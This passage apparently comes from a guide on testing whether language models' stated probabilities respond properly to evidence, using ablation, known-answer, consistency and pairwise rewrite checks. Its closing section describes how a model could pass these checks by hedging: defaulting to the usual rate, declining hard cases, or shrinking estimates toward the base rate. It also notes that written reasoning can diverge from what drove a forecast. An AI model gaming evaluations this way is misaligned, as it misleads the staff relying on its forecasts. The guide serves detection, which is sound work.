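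The model's answers also vary between identical runs, typically with a standard deviation of about 2 points in the cancer-trial test. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a rise from 87% to 91% could easily be chance. Averaging ten runs of each version cuts this standard deviation to 0.9. DeepSeek would need many more runs, because in 21% of the trials its forecast jumped between 0 and 100.

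Before testing changes that shouldn't affect confidence, staff should decide how much movement to accept, such as 3 points. A few noisy runs with no clear difference don't prove that the model ignores copies.

Removing documents one at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. Removing either news report leaves the correct chance at 87%, as if neither mattered, but removing both lowers it to 59%. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) instead removes evidence in rounds until none is left. A fact-checking model should then answer that it has too little information. If it keeps its verdict, it is probably relying on what it learned in training.

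Staff should score the probability, not the explanation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompts. Across 1,303 comparisons, the change in the forecast correlated at only 0.215 with the change in the model's written reasoning. A model's explanation could therefore drop a report while its estimate stays the same, or leave out why the estimate changed.

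Passing one test also doesn't show that a model will pass another. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record, but its choices changed by less than 1 percentage point when Zhang and colleagues changed whether reports had independent origins. GPT-5.4 mostly ignored the records, but its choices changed by 70 points when independence changed. Both models scored 100% when a trusted record was enough to answer the question, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. Sol's choices may have changed so little only because the records had already determined them. Asking for probabilities instead of choices would show whether independence had any effect.

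Changing the inputs can't reveal an error that affects every answer equally. If removing the hospital statement lowers a model's confidence from 97% to 69%, the 28-point drop is correct, but both figures are 10 points too high. Li and colleagues designed SuffiCE to correct the opposite failure, in which confidence is right on average but doesn't respond to the evidence.

### Known answers and consistent answers

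In an invented world, a program can calculate the right probability, as in the problems about repeated reports from two sources. Staff can then see immediately that a stated 97% should have been 87%. If they had only outcomes, they would need about 45 settled headlines before that gap reached two standard errors.

These tests are good at separating errors in calculation from errors in judgment. Filbry, Melo and Gal found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) that reasoning brought recent models close to the exact answer in simple invented worlds, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code in harder ones. But the prompts supplied all the error rates, so a model that passes may still be unable to estimate how closely pharmacy sales follow admissions.

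Probabilities for related events can be checked for consistency even when the right answer is unknown. Filbry and colleagues asked models about overlapping events and looked for contradictions, such as giving a film a higher chance of scoring above a high rating than above a lower one. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most models gave contradictory answers in more than half of the scenarios for most of the consistency rules tested. When they asked the questions together, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30.

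For the flu estimate, the chance of more than 100 admissions is 87%, the chance of more than 110 is 64%, and the chance of 100 or fewer is 13%. Staff can ask the AI system for each probability in a separate conversation. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, although consistent answers can all be wrong too.

### Comparing a rewrite with its source

The pairwise test that Belem and colleagues developed can catch a morning briefing that changes "probably above 100" to "above 100". They validated it only on pairs of texts that make the same claim, so it suits rewrites better than it suits the first headline. A headline that combines a count of 90 with a report of 130 makes a claim that neither source makes, so there is no single text to compare it with.

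Older classifiers that scored one text at a time gave almost everything a high certainty score, which made changes hard to detect. A language model can compare two texts instead, but it also makes mistakes, and people often disagree about which text sounds surer. Staff should therefore have several people rate a sample and measure the model's error rates.

Suppose the judge flags 70% of inflated rewrites and 10% of faithful ones. If it flags 28% of all rewrites, the correction for imperfect graders estimates that 30% are actually inflated. This corrects the overall rate, but staff still won't know which of the flagged briefings are faithful. They also shouldn't use the judge's confidence to choose which cases people review unless they have checked its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* says researchers often assume that a judge's confidence is calibrated.

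### How a model could pass by hedging

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | A model that always states the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on outcomes | Overconfidence or underconfidence across many headlines | Confidence that doesn't distinguish between cases | Passes |
| Brier score compared with the usual rate | Confidence that adds no information | Which input caused an error | Ties with the usual rate |
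| Changed inputs | Confidence that ignores age, proxies, reliability or copies | The same error in every answer | Passes only where nothing should move |
| Known answers | Errors in weighing evidence, even in one case | Bad estimates of real sources' error rates | Fails in most cases |
| Consistency between answers | Probabilities that contradict one another | Consistent but wrong probabilities | Fails if it uses one rate for every threshold |
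| Comparison with the source | Certainty that changes in a rewrite | Sources that were too sure to begin with | Passes if the test counts only inflation |

A model can also hedge by choosing a safe headline, leaving out the probability, or declining to answer in difficult weeks. Staff can prevent this by setting the threshold themselves, requiring a probability, and entering the usual rate whenever the model doesn't give one.

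A subtler kind of hedging moves every probability partway towards the usual rate. If that rate is 60% and the model goes halfway, it will give about 74% instead of 87%, and about 60% instead of 59% when the hospital statement is missing. The probability still falls when the evidence gets weaker, so a test that checks only the direction of the change would miss the hedging. But it falls by 14 points instead of 28, and staff can see this by comparing it with the calculated answer. Without a calculation, they would need about 25 independent headlines rated at 74% to notice that 87% of them were coming true.
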